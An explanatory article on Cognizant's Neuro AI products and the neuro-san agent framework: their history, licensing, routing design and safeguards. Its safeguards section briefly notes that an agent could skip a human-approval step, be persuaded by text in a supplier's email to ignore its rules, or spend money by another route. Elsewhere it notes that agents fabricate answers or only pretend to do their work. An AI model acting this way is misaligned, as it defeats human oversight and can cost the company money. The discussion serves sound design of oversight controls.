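# Babak Hodjat and Cognizant's Neuro AI and neuro-san multi-agent tools

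## What are Neuro AI, the Multi-Agent Accelerator and neuro-san?

Neuro AI, the Neuro AI Multi-Agent Accelerator and neuro-san are software from Cognizant for using AI inside companies. Cognizant is an IT services company in Teaneck, New Jersey, that builds and runs systems for other businesses. The Neuro AI platform helps a company find a decision that AI could improve and build a prototype for it. The Accelerator is a commercial product for building networks of AI agents, which are specialised programs that hand work to one another. It is built on neuro-san, a framework whose code anyone can download. Babak Hodjat, who heads AI at Cognizant, argues that businesses should run on networks like these instead of on one all-purpose agent.

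Hodjat took a doctorate at Kyushu University in Japan and in 1998 co-founded a startup, Dejima, with friends from there. Dejima patented a way of building interfaces out of software agents. Sources differ on how much this work contributed to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. His author biography, VentureBeat's *Babak Hodjat, Cognizant*, calls it "the technology behind Apple's Siri". Briefly's *A co-creator of the tech behind Siri gives his take* makes the narrower claim that Dejima's technology became part of the basis for CALO, a large research project funded by the US government. The research institute SRI led CALO and spun Siri off as a company in 2007, and SRI's *Siri* credits the institute's own decades of research, CALO and joint work with the Swiss institute EPFL. More than 300 researchers from 22 institutions worked on CALO, according to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, so the narrower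 claim is plausible and the broader one is probably too generous. Hodjat later co-founded and ran Sentient Technologies, an AI company that raised over $143 million, worked on trading and online retail, and closed in 2019. He now leads Cognizant's AI lab, which opened in San Francisco in March 2024. Risto Miikkulainen, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, supervises the lab's research, as Digitalisation World's *Cognizant unveils Advanced Artificial Intelligence Lab* reported. For years Hodjat's title was chief technology officer for AI. Reuters' *Threat to large IT firms 'overblown', Cognizant's AI chief says* called him chief AI officer in February 2026 but kept the old title in the photo caption, so the change probably dates from about then.

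### Agents, and why Hodjat wants many of them

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot book a meeting room or look up a payslip. An agent is an LLM that has a role set out in a prompt (its written instructions) and can call other agents or tools, such as a database query. A multi-agent system, or agent network, is a group of agents that each have their own role and pass requests and answers to one another.

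In a 2024 interview, Tech Brew's *Cognizant’s CTO of AI on how his lab is crafting generative AI*, Hodjat explained how he came to the idea. Cognizant has a large intranet with separate apps for HR, finance and so on. When ChatGPT appeared, the intranet's managers wanted a chat box at the top, and the app teams each wanted one too. An employee would then type "I want to fill out my timesheet" into the top-level box, be sent to the timesheet app, and have to type the same thing again. The obvious fix is to let the top-level LLM pass the request to the timesheet app's LLM in ordinary English, which gives the company a small agent network even if nobody planned one.

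He sees further benefits in this arrangement. Because the agents state their intentions in plain language rather than making calls in a fixed format, a team can replace the timesheet system or redefine its interface without breaking everything connected to it. Each agent can also log what it intends to do and why, so that someone can check the log against the company's rules. Hodjat grants that the LLM inside each agent remains a black box, but argues that the workflow around it becomes easier to inspect. He is right about that, though the log is itself LLM output, and an agent's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer.

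He also blames much of LLMs' hallucination, their tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, on the habit of relying on a single model. People ask one huge model a question and count on whatever it absorbed in training, without telling it where to look or asking it to list what it found. But a single agent can also be told to consult a given source and record its steps, so his argument supports giving good instructions more than it supports using many agents.

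The case for division has to rest on something else. *Neuro SAN Data-Driven Agents*, the developers' own description of neuro-san on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, says that people bring their hardest problems to one LLM expecting "an adult PhD" and get "a high-school intern", because the scope is too big for one model. It proposes giving several agents smaller jobs instead. This argument should weaken as models improve. The timesheet argument holds up better, because companies consist of departments that own their own systems and data, and they would still want to maintain and upgrade those separately even if a single model could in principle do everything.

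### From the Neuro AI platform to neuro-san

"Neuro AI" is both a brand and a product, which causes a lot of confusion. The product came first. Cognizant launched it as a company-wide platform for its existing AI tools and announced a multi-agent version on 16 October 2024 (Cognizant, 2024).

The platform is for building models that recommend actions as well as forecast results, which Cognizant calls decisioning. A retailer that wants to set better prices, for example, starts with Opportunity Finder, an LLM assistant that suggests business decisions where AI might help and assists in scoping them. The retailer then imports its own anonymised data or has the platform generate synthetic data. Next, in the Model Orchestrator, the user arranges the steps of the work by dragging and dropping them. LLMs help to clean the data, and machine learning models learn to predict outcomes, such as how many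 units will sell at a given price. Evolutionary AI then searches for a good decision by generating many candidate strategies and repeatedly keeping and varying those that score well. After training, the user can query the best models through a web page or another LLM assistant, and take away the model code to develop further.

Cognizant promises that business leaders can get from a blank page to the start of a model "in just minutes". That may well be true of the prototype, but a pricing model trained on synthetic data can only show what such a tool would look like and how it would behave. The retailer would still have to find out how real customers will respond, which usually takes longer.

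Agents in this platform help a person build a decision model. With the next product, the Neuro AI Multi-Agent Accelerator, customers build the agent network itself. Cognizant (2025) announced the Accelerator on 16 January, together with a Multi-Agent Services Suite. The Accelerator is the development framework, and the suite is a service Cognizant sells to help customers put networks into production and manage them there.

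Four months later, on 22 May, Cognizant (2025) announced that it had "open-sourced" the Accelerator for research and academic use. It released the code on the software-hosting site GitHub under a new name, neuro-san, along with a companion, neuro-san-studio. Hodjat explained in CRN's *Cognizant Open-Sources Its Neuro AI Multi-Agent Accelerator* that "san" stands for "system of agent networks".

Neuro-san is the engine that runs networks of agents, either as a library inside another program or as a server. A user describes a network in a HOCON file, a readable configuration file that defines the agents, their prompts, their tools and the links between them. Writing this file takes no programming, so someone who knows insurance claims but not Python can in theory do it. Agents in the same network can use models from different suppliers. When a job needs exact arithmetic or a call to a web service,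 a programmer adds a coded tool, which is ordinary Python that an agent can call. In one of the package's sample networks, which carries over the idea of the older platform, an agent gathers the details of a decision and calls a "prescriptor", which calls one or more "predictors".

Most newcomers would start with the studio. Cognizant's *Neuro SAN Studio* describes it as a playground for the framework, with tutorials, a visual interface and more than 80 ready-made networks for uses ranging from airline baggage rules to bank compliance. The best known is the Agent Network Designer, which takes a user's description of a company or process and writes the configuration file for a new network. Hodjat told CRN that the result was a great starting point but that work remained to "ground" it, meaning to tie the agents to a company's real data and systems.

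Cognizant now distinguishes neuro-san from the Accelerator. According to its current product page, *Build Multi-Agent Systems In Minutes*, neuro-san "powers" the Accelerator, which adds enterprise features and services for running networks at scale. Cognizant's May announcement suggested that it had given away the whole Accelerator, and Miikkulainen also treated the two as names for the same thing in a message to a researchers' mailing list that week.

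| Name | Announced | What it is | How it relates to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro AI platform | Multi-agent version 16 October 2024 | Tool for finding, modelling and testing business decisions | Shares the brand; a separate product from the Accelerator |
| Multi-Agent Accelerator | 16 January 2025 | Commercial product for building and running agent networks | Contains neuro-san, plus enterprise features |
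| Multi-Agent Services Suite | 16 January 2025 | Paid help with deployment and management | Goes with the Accelerator |
| neuro-san | 22 May 2025 | Framework that runs agent networks | The engine of the Accelerator and the studio |
| neuro-san-studio | 22 May 2025 | Examples, tutorials and development tools | Sits on top of neuro-san |

Since then, Cognizant has mostly added connections to other companies' software. At its May 2025 release, the Accelerator could already work with agents from Salesforce's Agentforce and Google's Agentspace. It also supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for linking models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents. Cognizant called the MCP support "native" at the time, but in November 2025 its *Neuro SAN Update* (2025) described the framework as still "progressing toward" native support. With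 that update, a neuro-san server could also act as an MCP server, so outside programs could call its networks as well as be called by them. The update also improved tracing, which lets developers follow a request from agent to agent.

Cognizant (2026) next announced, on 18 June, that the Accelerator now works with AI agents from ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to handle IT tickets and internal requests. Customers can coordinate these agents alongside their own and those of other suppliers. Two weeks earlier, Cognizant (2026) had announced another ServiceNow partnership, which links Neuro AI Trust, a separate product for governing AI systems, to ServiceNow's AI Control Tower.

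On 20 July, neuro-san also became available on Amazon's cloud marketplace. According to Cognizant's *Neuro San Is Now Available on AWS Marketplace* (2026), a company can launch a preconfigured copy in its own Amazon account, add its keys for whichever AI supplier it uses, and start building. A browser version needs no installation.

### Is neuro-san open source?

It is now. For roughly its first six months it was not, at least in the sense in which most programmers use the words.

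The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition of open source that most of the industry uses. Besides readable code, it requires a licence that lets people modify the software and pass it on, and that doesn't exclude any field of use, such as business. Free-software advocates take the same position. In an expert report for a lawsuit over the database Neo4j, Bradley Kuhn, a former executive director of the Free Software Foundation, wrote that copyleft licences, which require people to pass on the same freedoms with the software, secure the right to copy, change and redistribute it both commercially and non-commercially.

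Neuro-san's original licence failed that test. Hodjat told CRN in May 2025 that it was an academic research licence and did not allow commercial use. Researchers and developers could experiment with the code and contribute to it, but a business needed a commercial licence from Cognizant to run it. The usual term for such software is "source-available". Cognizant used "Open-Sources" in the headline of its announcement, though the announcement did include the restriction "for research and academic use".

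Hodjat's reason for barring commercial use was that companies need professionals to build these networks out and ground them, and "we think we're the best people to do so". He has a point, because an agent network that a novice has wired to a payroll system could do real damage. But a firm that sells such services would be expected to think this, and a capable in-house team has the skills to do the work whether or not commercial use is allowed.

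The restriction conflicted with another goal Hodjat described in the same interview. He said that Cognizant hoped to establish neuro-san as "the de facto standard" for building multi-agent systems at scale, and that it had found no other platform to match it on scale, interoperability, simplicity and safety features. For a platform to become a standard, other people have to build on it, and most people who build business software do so for money. Hodjat described LangChain, the library on which Cognizant built neuro-san, as almost a de facto standard for agentic systems, and LangChain's licence allows commercial use.

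On 20 November 2025 Cognizant announced that it had moved neuro-san's core engine from the Academic Source License to Apache 2.0, a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the software, including inside closed products. It grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents, but not to Cognizant's trademarks. People who redistribute the software must keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. Cognizant said the switch would make integration easier, increase collaboration and end "dependency-scan concerns". Large companies scan the libraries they use, and the scanners tend to flag custom academic licences. Cognizant did not return to Hodjat's argument about leaving the work to professionals.

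The November announcement covers the core engine but not neuro-san-studio, so a company that wants to sell something built from the studio's example networks should first check the licence file in that repository. The lab still describes its whole catalogue of open-source software, which includes neuro-san, as Cognizant software "designed for research purposes" and asks commercial users to get in touch. That request looks outdated for the neuro-san engine, since Apache 2.0 requires no such permission. The commercial licence that Cognizant still offers is for the Accelerator.

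It is less clear whether neuro-san still stands apart from its rivals, as Hodjat claimed in 2025. Cognizant's product page compares it with five other frameworks on six features that Cognizant chose, and neuro-san gets full marks on all six. Even in this comparison, Google's Agent Development Kit lacks only one feature, the ability to define a network entirely in configuration files.

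## How does a neuro-san network divide work and pass on a request?

When a neuro-san agent receives a request, it decides whether it can handle all or part of it and passes the rest to other agents it knows. Hodjat helped design this method, called Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture (AAOSA), at Kyushu University in 1998, before there were LLMs to run it.

### The 1998 design

In some 1990s systems, programs cooperated through a go-between. In the Open Agent Architecture, for example, every message went through programs called facilitators, which sat above the others. Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya, in *An Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture* (1998), proposed spreading that job across all the agents instead.

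Each of their agents has three parts. The process unit does the agent's own job, such as enlarging a map, and its designer can write it in any way. The communications unit determines whether a request belongs to the agent or should go elsewhere. It holds a table that matches patterns to actions, and an address book of other agents and what they can do. The rewards unit receives feedback on how earlier requests turned out. It keeps the agent's share of the reward, passes the rest back to the agents that sent the request, and helps correct the table and the address book.

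When a request arrives, the communications unit finds the closest stored pattern and gives the match a confidence score. If the score falls below a threshold, the agent forwards the request to another agent that it is confident can handle it. If it can't identify one, it either picks an action at random, favoring the more likely ones, or forwards the request anyway.

The paper's example is a travel map on a screen. If a request contains "go" or "shift", the map agent sends it to a shifting agent. If it contains "bigger", "magnify" or "I can't see", the map agent sends it to a magnification agent, so the map agent doesn't need to be able to magnify anything.

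*Adaptive Interaction Using the Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture (AAOSA)*, a companion paper by Hodjat and Amamiya, describes a harder case, in which the user types "move it closer". The top agent sends the message IS-THIS-YOURS? to the agents below it. The hotel and restaurant agents answer NOT-MINE, but the magnification and shifting agents both answer IT-IS-MINE. The map agent above those two reports the conflict, and the top agent tells it to resolve the conflict because no other agent has made a better claim. The map agent then asks the user, "Do you mean magnification or shifting?" The user picks magnification, and the map agent remembers the answer and passes the request on.

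In its simplest form, this learning only memorises what the user said, so "bring it nearer" would presumably prompt the same question again. Neither paper reports any measurements.

### What changed with LLMs

Hodjat published an LLM version of AAOSA in VentureBeat in December 2024. The article, *Getting started with AI agents (part 1)*, gives a sample prompt with five instructions that turns an ordinary agent into an AAOSA agent. When the agent receives an inquiry, it finds out which of the agents below it are responsible for all or part of it, and asks those agents what they need to know. Once it has that information, it delegates the inquiry to them, waits for all their replies, and compiles these into one response. The last instruction tells the agent that others may call it in the same way, so the prompt works at every level of the network.

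An agent calls each agent below it as a function with two required arguments, the text of the inquiry and a mode. The mode determines whether the lower agent decides if the inquiry falls within its responsibilities, lists what it needs, or answers. A lower agent may therefore receive up to three calls about a single question.

In *Getting started with AI agents (part 1)*, an employee tells the company's search box that their partner has died. The top agent brings in HR and legal agents, which consult benefits, payroll and legal advice agents below them. The benefits agent needs to know which plans are involved and whether the partner was a dependent, while the payroll agent needs the company's policy on bereavement leave. An agent that receives such a list first checks whether other agents can supply the facts, and sends the question up towards the user only if they can't. The employee should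 then have to answer the question about dependents but not look up the leave policy. (Hodjat adds that early versions of Siri used AAOSA, which is again the broad version of the Siri claim.)

| | 1998 design | neuro-san |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent interprets a request | Compares it with stored patterns | An LLM reads it |
| When it passes a request on | Its confidence score falls below a threshold | Its prompt tells it to, if it is unsure or the request is outside its role |
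| Where it can send a request | An address book that changes during use | A list of tools in the configuration file |
| How it asks other agents | Fixed messages such as IS-THIS-YOURS? | A function call with an inquiry and a mode |
| How it improves | Rewards drawn from the user's reactions | People edit the prompts or fine-tune the model |

Neuro-san does not seem to have kept the learning from rewards. The developers' description on PyPI, *NeuroAI data-driven System for multi-Agent Networks*, lists private data channels, fallback models and test tools among many other features, but no reward or learning unit. In the second part of his article for VentureBeat, Hodjat calls it a common misconception that generative AI improves with use. He suggests that a company collect each agent's logs, label the behaviour it prefers, and fine-tune the model by training it further on those examples.

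An LLM usually understands a phrase like "bring it nearer" without being taught it, so an agent has less need to learn each user's phrases. But if a neuro-san agent sends payroll questions to the wrong department, it can keep doing so until somebody reads the logs and corrects the routing.

### The parts of a network

For each agent in a network, the HOCON file gives a name, a description that tells other agents what it does, the information a caller must supply, its instructions, and the tools it may call, which can include other agents. Daniel Fink, an engineer at the company, explains in Cognizant's *Agents as Tool* (2025) that the file sets out "what can call what, not what will call what". The agents themselves decide which calls to make each time a request comes in.

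Cognizant supplies AAOSA with the studio in a file named aaosa.hocon. Developers can insert its standard passages of text into the agents' prompts in a network's file.

Every network has one front man, the agent that takes the user's input and gives the final answer. The agents below it each hold a separate conversation with an LLM, so no single model has to fit the whole job into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Several agents can also work at the same time. A company might use a cheap, fast model for an agent that summarises documents and a stronger one for an agent that plans, and name a fallback in case a supplier's service goes down.

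A network can also call another network as though it were a single agent, even if that network runs on a different server. Cognizant's *Neuro SAN* (2025) gives the example of a company that runs the agents handling private data on its own machines and the general ones in the cloud.

In Cognizant's *NeuroSAN* (2025), Fink lists jobs that should not go to an LLM, including counting repetitions, working through complicated and/or conditions, keeping secrets and copying long passages exactly. A programmer writes a coded tool for these jobs. The LLM chooses when to call the tool and fills in its arguments, neuro-san runs the Python code, and the result goes back to the agent.

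People can write the HOCON file by hand or have the Agent Network Designer, itself a network of agents, draft it. Given a request for a retailer's customer support team, the Designer might propose a support agent, a product lookup agent and a returns policy agent, save the file, and suggest questions to try. The user can then add or remove agents in plain language. Cognizant's *Vibe Coding Agentic Networks You Can Actually Deploy with neuro-san* (2026) warns that some agents in an early draft may only simulate what they are supposed to do. For example, a returns agent that isn't yet connected to a real returns policy could still give a fluent answer.

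### A baggage question, step by step

One of the sample networks answers questions about an airline's policies. Cognizant printed part of a log from May 2025 in which a user asks about checked baggage:

1. The front man, Airline 360 Assistant, receives the question and passes it to the Baggage_Handling agent.
2. Baggage_Handling passes it to a narrower agent, Checked_Baggage.
3. Checked_Baggage calls ExtractDocs, a tool that fetches text from the airline's documents.
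4. Checked_Baggage writes an answer with size limits, weight limits and fees, which travels back up to the user.

The answer the user sees matches the one logged for Checked_Baggage almost word for word, so the two agents above it seem to have done no compiling. For a simple question like this one, they only need to find the right specialist.

An accounting entry a few seconds earlier in the log, probably for the user's previous question, records six requests to the LLM, a time of 18 seconds and a cost of about four US cents. About 92% of the tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers charge, were input to the models, and 8% were output. Dividing work among agents tends to increase the input because each agent has its own instructions, which the model must also process.

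The answer also includes a warning that baggage fees "will increase" from 24 February 2024, which was 15 months in the past. The request reached the right agent, but the document was apparently out of date, and adding more agents won't fix that kind of mistake.

### What sly_data hides

Agents sometimes need to pass on data that an LLM should not see or handle, such as a password or an account balance. Neuro-san puts this data in sly_data, a set of named values sent separately from the conversation. For example, the user's program can put a login there, and a coded tool can read it without the login appearing in a prompt.

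Cognizant demonstrates this with Music Nerd Pro Sly, a small network that answers questions about music and charges an imaginary $3 for each. It has a front man and one coded tool, the Accountant.

The user asks which band wrote "Yellow Submarine". The front man answers that it was the Beatles and calls the Accountant tool, which checks sly_data for a value named `running_cost`. There is none yet, so the tool starts from zero, adds 3.0 and stores the result. The user then asks, "Where are they from?" The front man uses the earlier conversation to identify "they" as the Beatles and answers Liverpool. The Accountant adds another 3.0 to the stored value and saves 6.0.

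The user sees the total each time because of the "allow" setting in the front man's part of the HOCON file. It lets `running_cost` go "upstream" to whoever called the agent, which here is the user's program. Neuro-san shares no sly_data between agents or with the user unless the file permits it, which is a sensible default. Someone checking the network's security can read the permissions in one place.

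In this example, the front man's LLM can still see the totals, 3.0 and 6.0, because the Accountant also returns each new total as its result, and neuro-san puts a tool's result into the context of the agent that called it. But the LLM can't miscopy or change the stored figure that the Accountant will add to next time. To keep a salary or a password from the model, a programmer has to leave it out of the tool's result as well.

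### Hodjat's rules for dividing the work

Hodjat advises companies to map who does what before they build any agents. They can start with an organisation chart, but he prefers workflows because the same employee deals with different people depending on the task. An agent then represents each app, person or existing agent in the workflow.

Probably the next most common mistake is giving one agent too much to do. Hodjat calls this overloading, and wrote in VentureBeat that the LLMs of the time could not reliably follow long, detailed instructions. His remedy is granularization, which means splitting the agent into several connected agents with smaller jobs. The idea goes back to 1998, when Hodjat and Amamiya hoped that overloaded agents might one day divide by themselves like single-celled organisms. In 2024, his lab was working on automating the split. However, every extra agent means more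 LLM calls and a longer wait.

He also warns against a coordinator that calls all the other agents, because it is a single point of failure and its role soon becomes complicated. He suggests a pipeline, in which one agent finishes its part and hands the work to the next. Agents should keep their context private and clear it when a new request begins. For example, a payroll agent doesn't need the employee's earlier conversation about a broken laptop, and might be confused by it.

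Agents can also get stuck talking to each other forever, which Hodjat calls a tailspin. To make this less likely, he wants networks without loops, so that no agent can be both above and below another, even indirectly. Fink lists "recursive graphs" among the arrangements neuro-san allows, so it seems to leave avoiding loops to whoever writes the file. Hodjat also recommends a timeout that ends the exchange and starts over if the messages pile up or repeat themselves. That works well for a question about baggage, but if an agent has already placed an order, starting over could place it twice.

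### Is there a central controller?

The front man receives all of the user's input and passes back all answers. Although Cognizant says that requests move through a network "without a single fixed central router", its article on the Designer describes "a central coordinating agent" that sends subtasks to the other agents.

Both descriptions can be true, depending on the shape of the network. In the airline network, the front man only had to choose Baggage_Handling and needed no information about Checked_Baggage or the document tool, so the routing was spread over several agents. But Cognizant reports that networks for step-by-step processes tend to end up as one hub with many spokes. The front man in such a network holds the outline of the whole process and calls each agent in turn, which makes it the coordinator that Hodjat advises against. In any network, a request that the front man misinterprets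 may never reach the right specialist.

The 1998 design also had central parts. All input passed through one agent, and a server gave every agent its address. AAOSA is more fairly described as decentralising the choice of which agent does the work than as having no centre.

Hodjat now has less faith in agents that organise themselves. In HFS Research's April 2026 interview, *How Cognizant builds the agent OS to win your AI future*, he said it was "probably naive" to expect large, semi-autonomous agents to coordinate ad hoc. He wants smaller agents, more deliberately engineered links between them, and some central control through what he calls a trust layer.

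I think the weaker point of AAOSA is that its routing depends on LLMs following their instructions, which would be true with or without a centre.

In the 1998 design, ordinary code compared an agent's score with a threshold. If the score was too low, the agent forwarded the request if it knew of another agent that could handle it. An LLM agent is instead instructed to look for help, and it may ignore that instruction. Fink writes that agents are prone to make up an answer when they should delegate, and that an agent told to call a particular tool will "(usually)" do so. If the front man in the music network skips the Accountant, the user isn't charged for the answer and the total is wrong, even if the tool's arithmetic is correct.

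Fink advises numbering the steps, naming the exact tool to call at each one, and naming any results that later steps will need. Newer models probably stray from such instructions less often than those of 2025. Still, a step that must happen every time, such as charging a customer, belongs in code that runs whether or not an LLM follows its instructions.

### Talking to agents from other companies

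AAOSA governs agents inside a neuro-san network. Agents from different suppliers need a shared protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A), while MCP links agents to tools. Dubach (2026) reports in *MCP vs A2A in 2026* that Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025.

Hodjat told HFS Research that MCP is reasonable for connecting agents to apps but "overused", because people also use it for communication between agents, which it wasn't designed for. He blames the lack of mature alternatives and says nobody has yet solved how an agent proves its identity. In research HFS did with Cognizant, enterprise adoption was only 8% for MCP, compared with 31% for custom-built orchestration, so the overuse he describes may be more common among enthusiasts than in large companies.

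One of neuro-san's own demonstrations uses MCP to call an outside agent that calculates body mass index. This is hard to object to for a single question with a single answer, since neuro-san's agents already call one another as tools. Hodjat's objection is stronger when two companies' agents must negotiate over several messages, or when one agent can spend money and the other must identify whom the first represents.

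## Where do humans and other safeguards come in?

Hodjat wants companies to decide which safeguards each of their agents needs. He lists the options in the second part of his 2024 article for VentureBeat, and adds that using all of them on every agent may be overkill, since they cost money and slow the network down. An agent that spends the company's money needs most of them, but one that looks up public holidays probably doesn't.

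### The safeguards and what they cost

A human intervention condition is a preset rule that makes an agent wait for a person to confirm an action before taking it. In Hodjat's example, a purchasing agent's prompt requires a human to confirm every purchase and includes an instruction to call a function named `check_with_human` and "not proceed until it returns a value". Someone has to take the time to answer each request, and a manager who has to confirm every box of printer paper will soon approve orders without reading them. Most companies would therefore want to set a price below which the agent can buy without confirmation.

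A safeguard agent checks another agent's planned actions without a person. The builder pairs the two agents, and the one being checked must submit some or all of its planned actions and wait for approval. The safeguard agent looks for behaviour that is risky, unethical or against the rules. It can work at any hour, but it adds at least one LLM call to every action it checks, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent it is checking.

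Hodjat's lab has also published a way to estimate how uncertain an LLM is about its output. The system generates several outputs for the same request and picks the one with the least uncertainty. Generating five answers takes roughly five times as much work as generating one, so Hodjat would save this for critical agents. The Deccan Herald reported that the agent also asks for human input once its uncertainty crosses a threshold. (The newspaper wrote that this happens when uncertainty falls below the threshold, which is presumably a mistake.) The method won't catch every error, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it consistently.

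The company needs a disengage button that stops all the agents at once if something goes badly wrong. But if the agents run payroll, stopping them also stops payroll. Hodjat therefore recommends a deterministic fallback, meaning ordinary software that does the essential work in fixed steps. This is probably the most expensive item on his list, because the company has to maintain a second way of doing the job, which may well be the old system the agents were supposed to replace.

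Work orders take much less work to set up. The builder gives an agent a placeholder tool in place of a connection to the purchasing system. The tool writes a report of suggested actions, and a person carries them out. Hodjat recommends this mainly as a quick way to get a network running before all the connections are ready. It is also a strong safeguard, since the agent can't buy anything, but the company doesn't save much labour until it replaces the placeholder.

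Finally, he wants companies to start small, launching a network in a sandbox, a controlled environment where mistakes do little harm, and then gradually replacing existing workflows. Testers can send requests directly to agents in the middle of the network as well as to the front man, and use generative AI to write difficult test cases. Because LLMs are inconsistent, an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next day. Testing therefore takes longer than for ordinary software, and the old workflow has to keep running in the meantime.

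### Why is a rule in a prompt weaker than one in code?

Hodjat says a builder can put a condition for human intervention in the agent's prompt or, for more critical uses, enforce it with deterministic code outside the agent. Enforcing it with code is much better for anything expensive or hard to undo.

As with the Accountant in the music network, the LLM will usually call `check_with_human` when its prompt tells it to, but nothing prevents it from calling the purchasing tool instead. It might lose track of the rule in a long conversation, or a supplier's email might contain text that persuades it to ignore the rule. Under Hodjat's sample wording, an agent that took its instructions literally could proceed even if the manager answered "no", because the function would still have returned a value.

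Suppose instead that the purchasing tool itself checks for a record of the manager's approval and refuses to place an order without one. An unapproved order then won't go through even if the agent loses track of the rule or misinterprets it. The builder must tie each approval to a particular item, quantity and price, or a manager who approves ten laptops might end up paying for a hundred. The builder must also make sure the agent has no other way to spend money, such as a browser with a saved credit card.

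Some rules are hard to write as code. "Ask a person about any order over $500" is easy, but "Ask a person about anything that might embarrass the company" requires judgement. For a rule like that, a safeguard agent might be the best available option, perhaps with a person as backup.

### Human responsibility and the trust layer

Hodjat wants to keep people involved because of responsibility as well as errors. In *How to ensure the safety of modern AI agents and multi-agent systems*, a January 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, he argues that humans will remain "the sole bearers of responsibility" for the foreseeable future, unless culture and society change dramatically. He therefore thinks companies should design agent networks so that humans have the final say and approve higher-risk behaviour. He doesn't define higher risk, but he contrasts actions in the outside world with running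 code in a container, where the company can limit the consequences.

However, a person can be formally responsible without having much control. If 400 approval requests arrive in a morning, the manager will be blamed for approving a bad one but will have little chance of spotting it. Hodjat seems to have had this problem in mind when he spoke to HFS Research in 2026. He said that full autonomy might be "a little bit of a bridge too far", but that he wanted to bring humans in where necessary "versus rubber stamping every decision". This fits the earlier article, which called for approval only of higher-risk behaviour. But something then has to sort the risky actions from the routine ones, and a mistake in that sorting could keep a dangerous action from reaching a person.

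Hodjat would give much of this work to a trust layer. Every agent would have to register with it, and the company would have full access to each agent's logs while the agent runs. The layer would apply guardrails and policies, and measure how far the company can trust the whole system and each of its parts. He wants the layer to do this continuously because the agents will meet situations nobody tested. He also admits that somebody first has to define "trust" unambiguously, and he offers no definition.

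According to Cognizant (2026), the chief information officer's department built, verified and launched a core network of agents, called the nucleus, for the company's own intranet. Other departments can build or buy more agents, but these must be verified and sandboxed before they join the nucleus, where authorised users can find them. One lesson Cognizant (2026) drew from the project was to define security guardrails and data boundaries before any agents go live.

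The trust layer mostly adds to the earlier emphasis on decentralised agents rather than contradicting it. It centralises decisions about which agents may take part and what they may do, but a payroll agent can still pass a question to a benefits agent without relying on a central system to route it.

In 2024 Hodjat presented safeguards as something to choose for each agent, but he now considers a shared, top-down layer essential for catching behaviour that emerges from many agents together. A layer that has to approve every action could become a single point of failure, a risk he warned about with coordinator agents. If it goes down, the company has to either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked.

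### Which safeguards come with neuro-san?

Neuro-san has good tools for seeing what agents did and limiting the data they share, but it leaves most decisions about stopping agents to the builder.

Besides protecting sly_data, neuro-san can trace each run, send the records to outside monitoring services, and restrict which users may access which networks, according to the feature list in a copy of its GitHub repository. For testing, it has reusable test cases, LLMs that can test a network, and an Assessor that sorts an agent's failures into types. The list doesn't include a ready-made human approval step or a disengage button. Neuro-san's fallback models only replace one LLM with another when a supplier's service fails, so they are not the deterministic fallback that Hodjat recommends.

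Since June 2026, builders have had a convenient place to put their own safeguards. Cognizant's *Neuro San Now Supports Middleware for AI Agents* (2026) introduces middleware, Python code that runs at fixed points in an agent's work, such as just before it calls a tool. The code can change the call, let it through or stop it. For example, a builder could write middleware that holds every purchase until it finds a matching approval, then attach it to the purchasing agent in the HOCON file, so that the rule would apply whatever the LLM decided.

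The three middleware classes that came with the release have other purposes, which are to summarise long conversations, narrow down the tools an agent can see, and make temporary copies of networks. Cognizant also supplies an example that uses LangChain middleware to remove phone numbers from an agent's output. Other class-based LangChain middleware works too, so a builder may not have to write an approval step from scratch. The builder should be careful about the sequence, because middleware runs as listed in the file. If an approval check comes before code that changes the quantity, the person may have approved a different quantity from the one ordered.

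Neuro AI Trust, which Cognizant (2026) launched on 1 July, is much closer to Hodjat's trust layer. It works with the Accelerator and with other companies' agents, but people who download neuro-san shouldn't assume it is included. "Guardian Agents" monitor the other agents' behavior, while a second layer checks each interaction against the company's policies and allows it, issues a warning or blocks it. The platform can also pause an uncertain or high-risk action and send it to a person, who can approve it, reject it or ask for more information. Compliance staff can change the policies without waiting for a new software release.

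| Hodjat's advice | In neuro-san | In Neuro AI Trust, according to Cognizant |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The builder adds it in a tool or middleware | Pauses risky or unclear actions for a reviewer |
| Safeguard agents | The builder adds them to the network | Guardian Agents |
| Uncertainty estimates | Not on the feature list | Not among the announced features |
| Disengage button with a fallback | Fallback LLMs only | Blocks individual actions |
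| Work orders | The builder writes a placeholder tool | Not among the announced features |
| Testing and gradual rollout | Test tools included; the company arranges the rollout | Not among the announced features |
| Full logs | Logging and tracing, without sly_data | Records that auditors can replay |

Cognizant's *How to Govern Agentic Systems in Real Time* (2026) illustrates the platform with a bank customer who asks why a $12,000 card payment was declined. Four agents, representing fraud monitoring, revenue, customer experience and risk policy, discuss the case and split two to two. Although no agent has done anything wrong, the platform detects the deadlock and sends the case to a person with the agents' votes, the evidence and the relevant policy. In another example, a customer makes several transfers that are each acceptable but together exceed a limit, which a check on one transfer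 at a time would miss.

Collecting the evidence in advance is a good way to address rubber-stamping, since a reviewer who has to search through logs will be tempted to skip the search. But these examples are illustrations, and Cognizant gives no figures for how many violations the platform misses or how many harmless actions it blocks. Its chief responsible AI officer, Amir Banifatemi, says the company knows the platform is effective "because we have applied it to our own AI systems". Using it on an intranet for 350,000 employees shows that it can run at that scale, but not how accurately it detects violations.

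Hodjat wants full access to the logs, but Cognizant keeps sly_data out of logs and monitoring systems so that salaries and passwords don't end up there. That is sensible, but an investigator may be unable to tell from the logs which bank account a tool paid. The company would need a separate, well-protected record for that.

### A product manager that runs by itself

In July 2026, Cognizant's *How to Build a Multi-Agent Product Manager with Neuro San* (2026) explained how to build a network that runs continuously. A version of it already helps the team that develops neuro-san. It does the following without waiting for someone to ask:

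- It wakes up on a schedule and inspects the team's board of development tickets. (The text puts this at once an hour, but the sample code has it every 15 minutes unless the user changes the setting.)
- It looks for new requests on Slack, the workplace chat service, and can also respond as soon as a message arrives.
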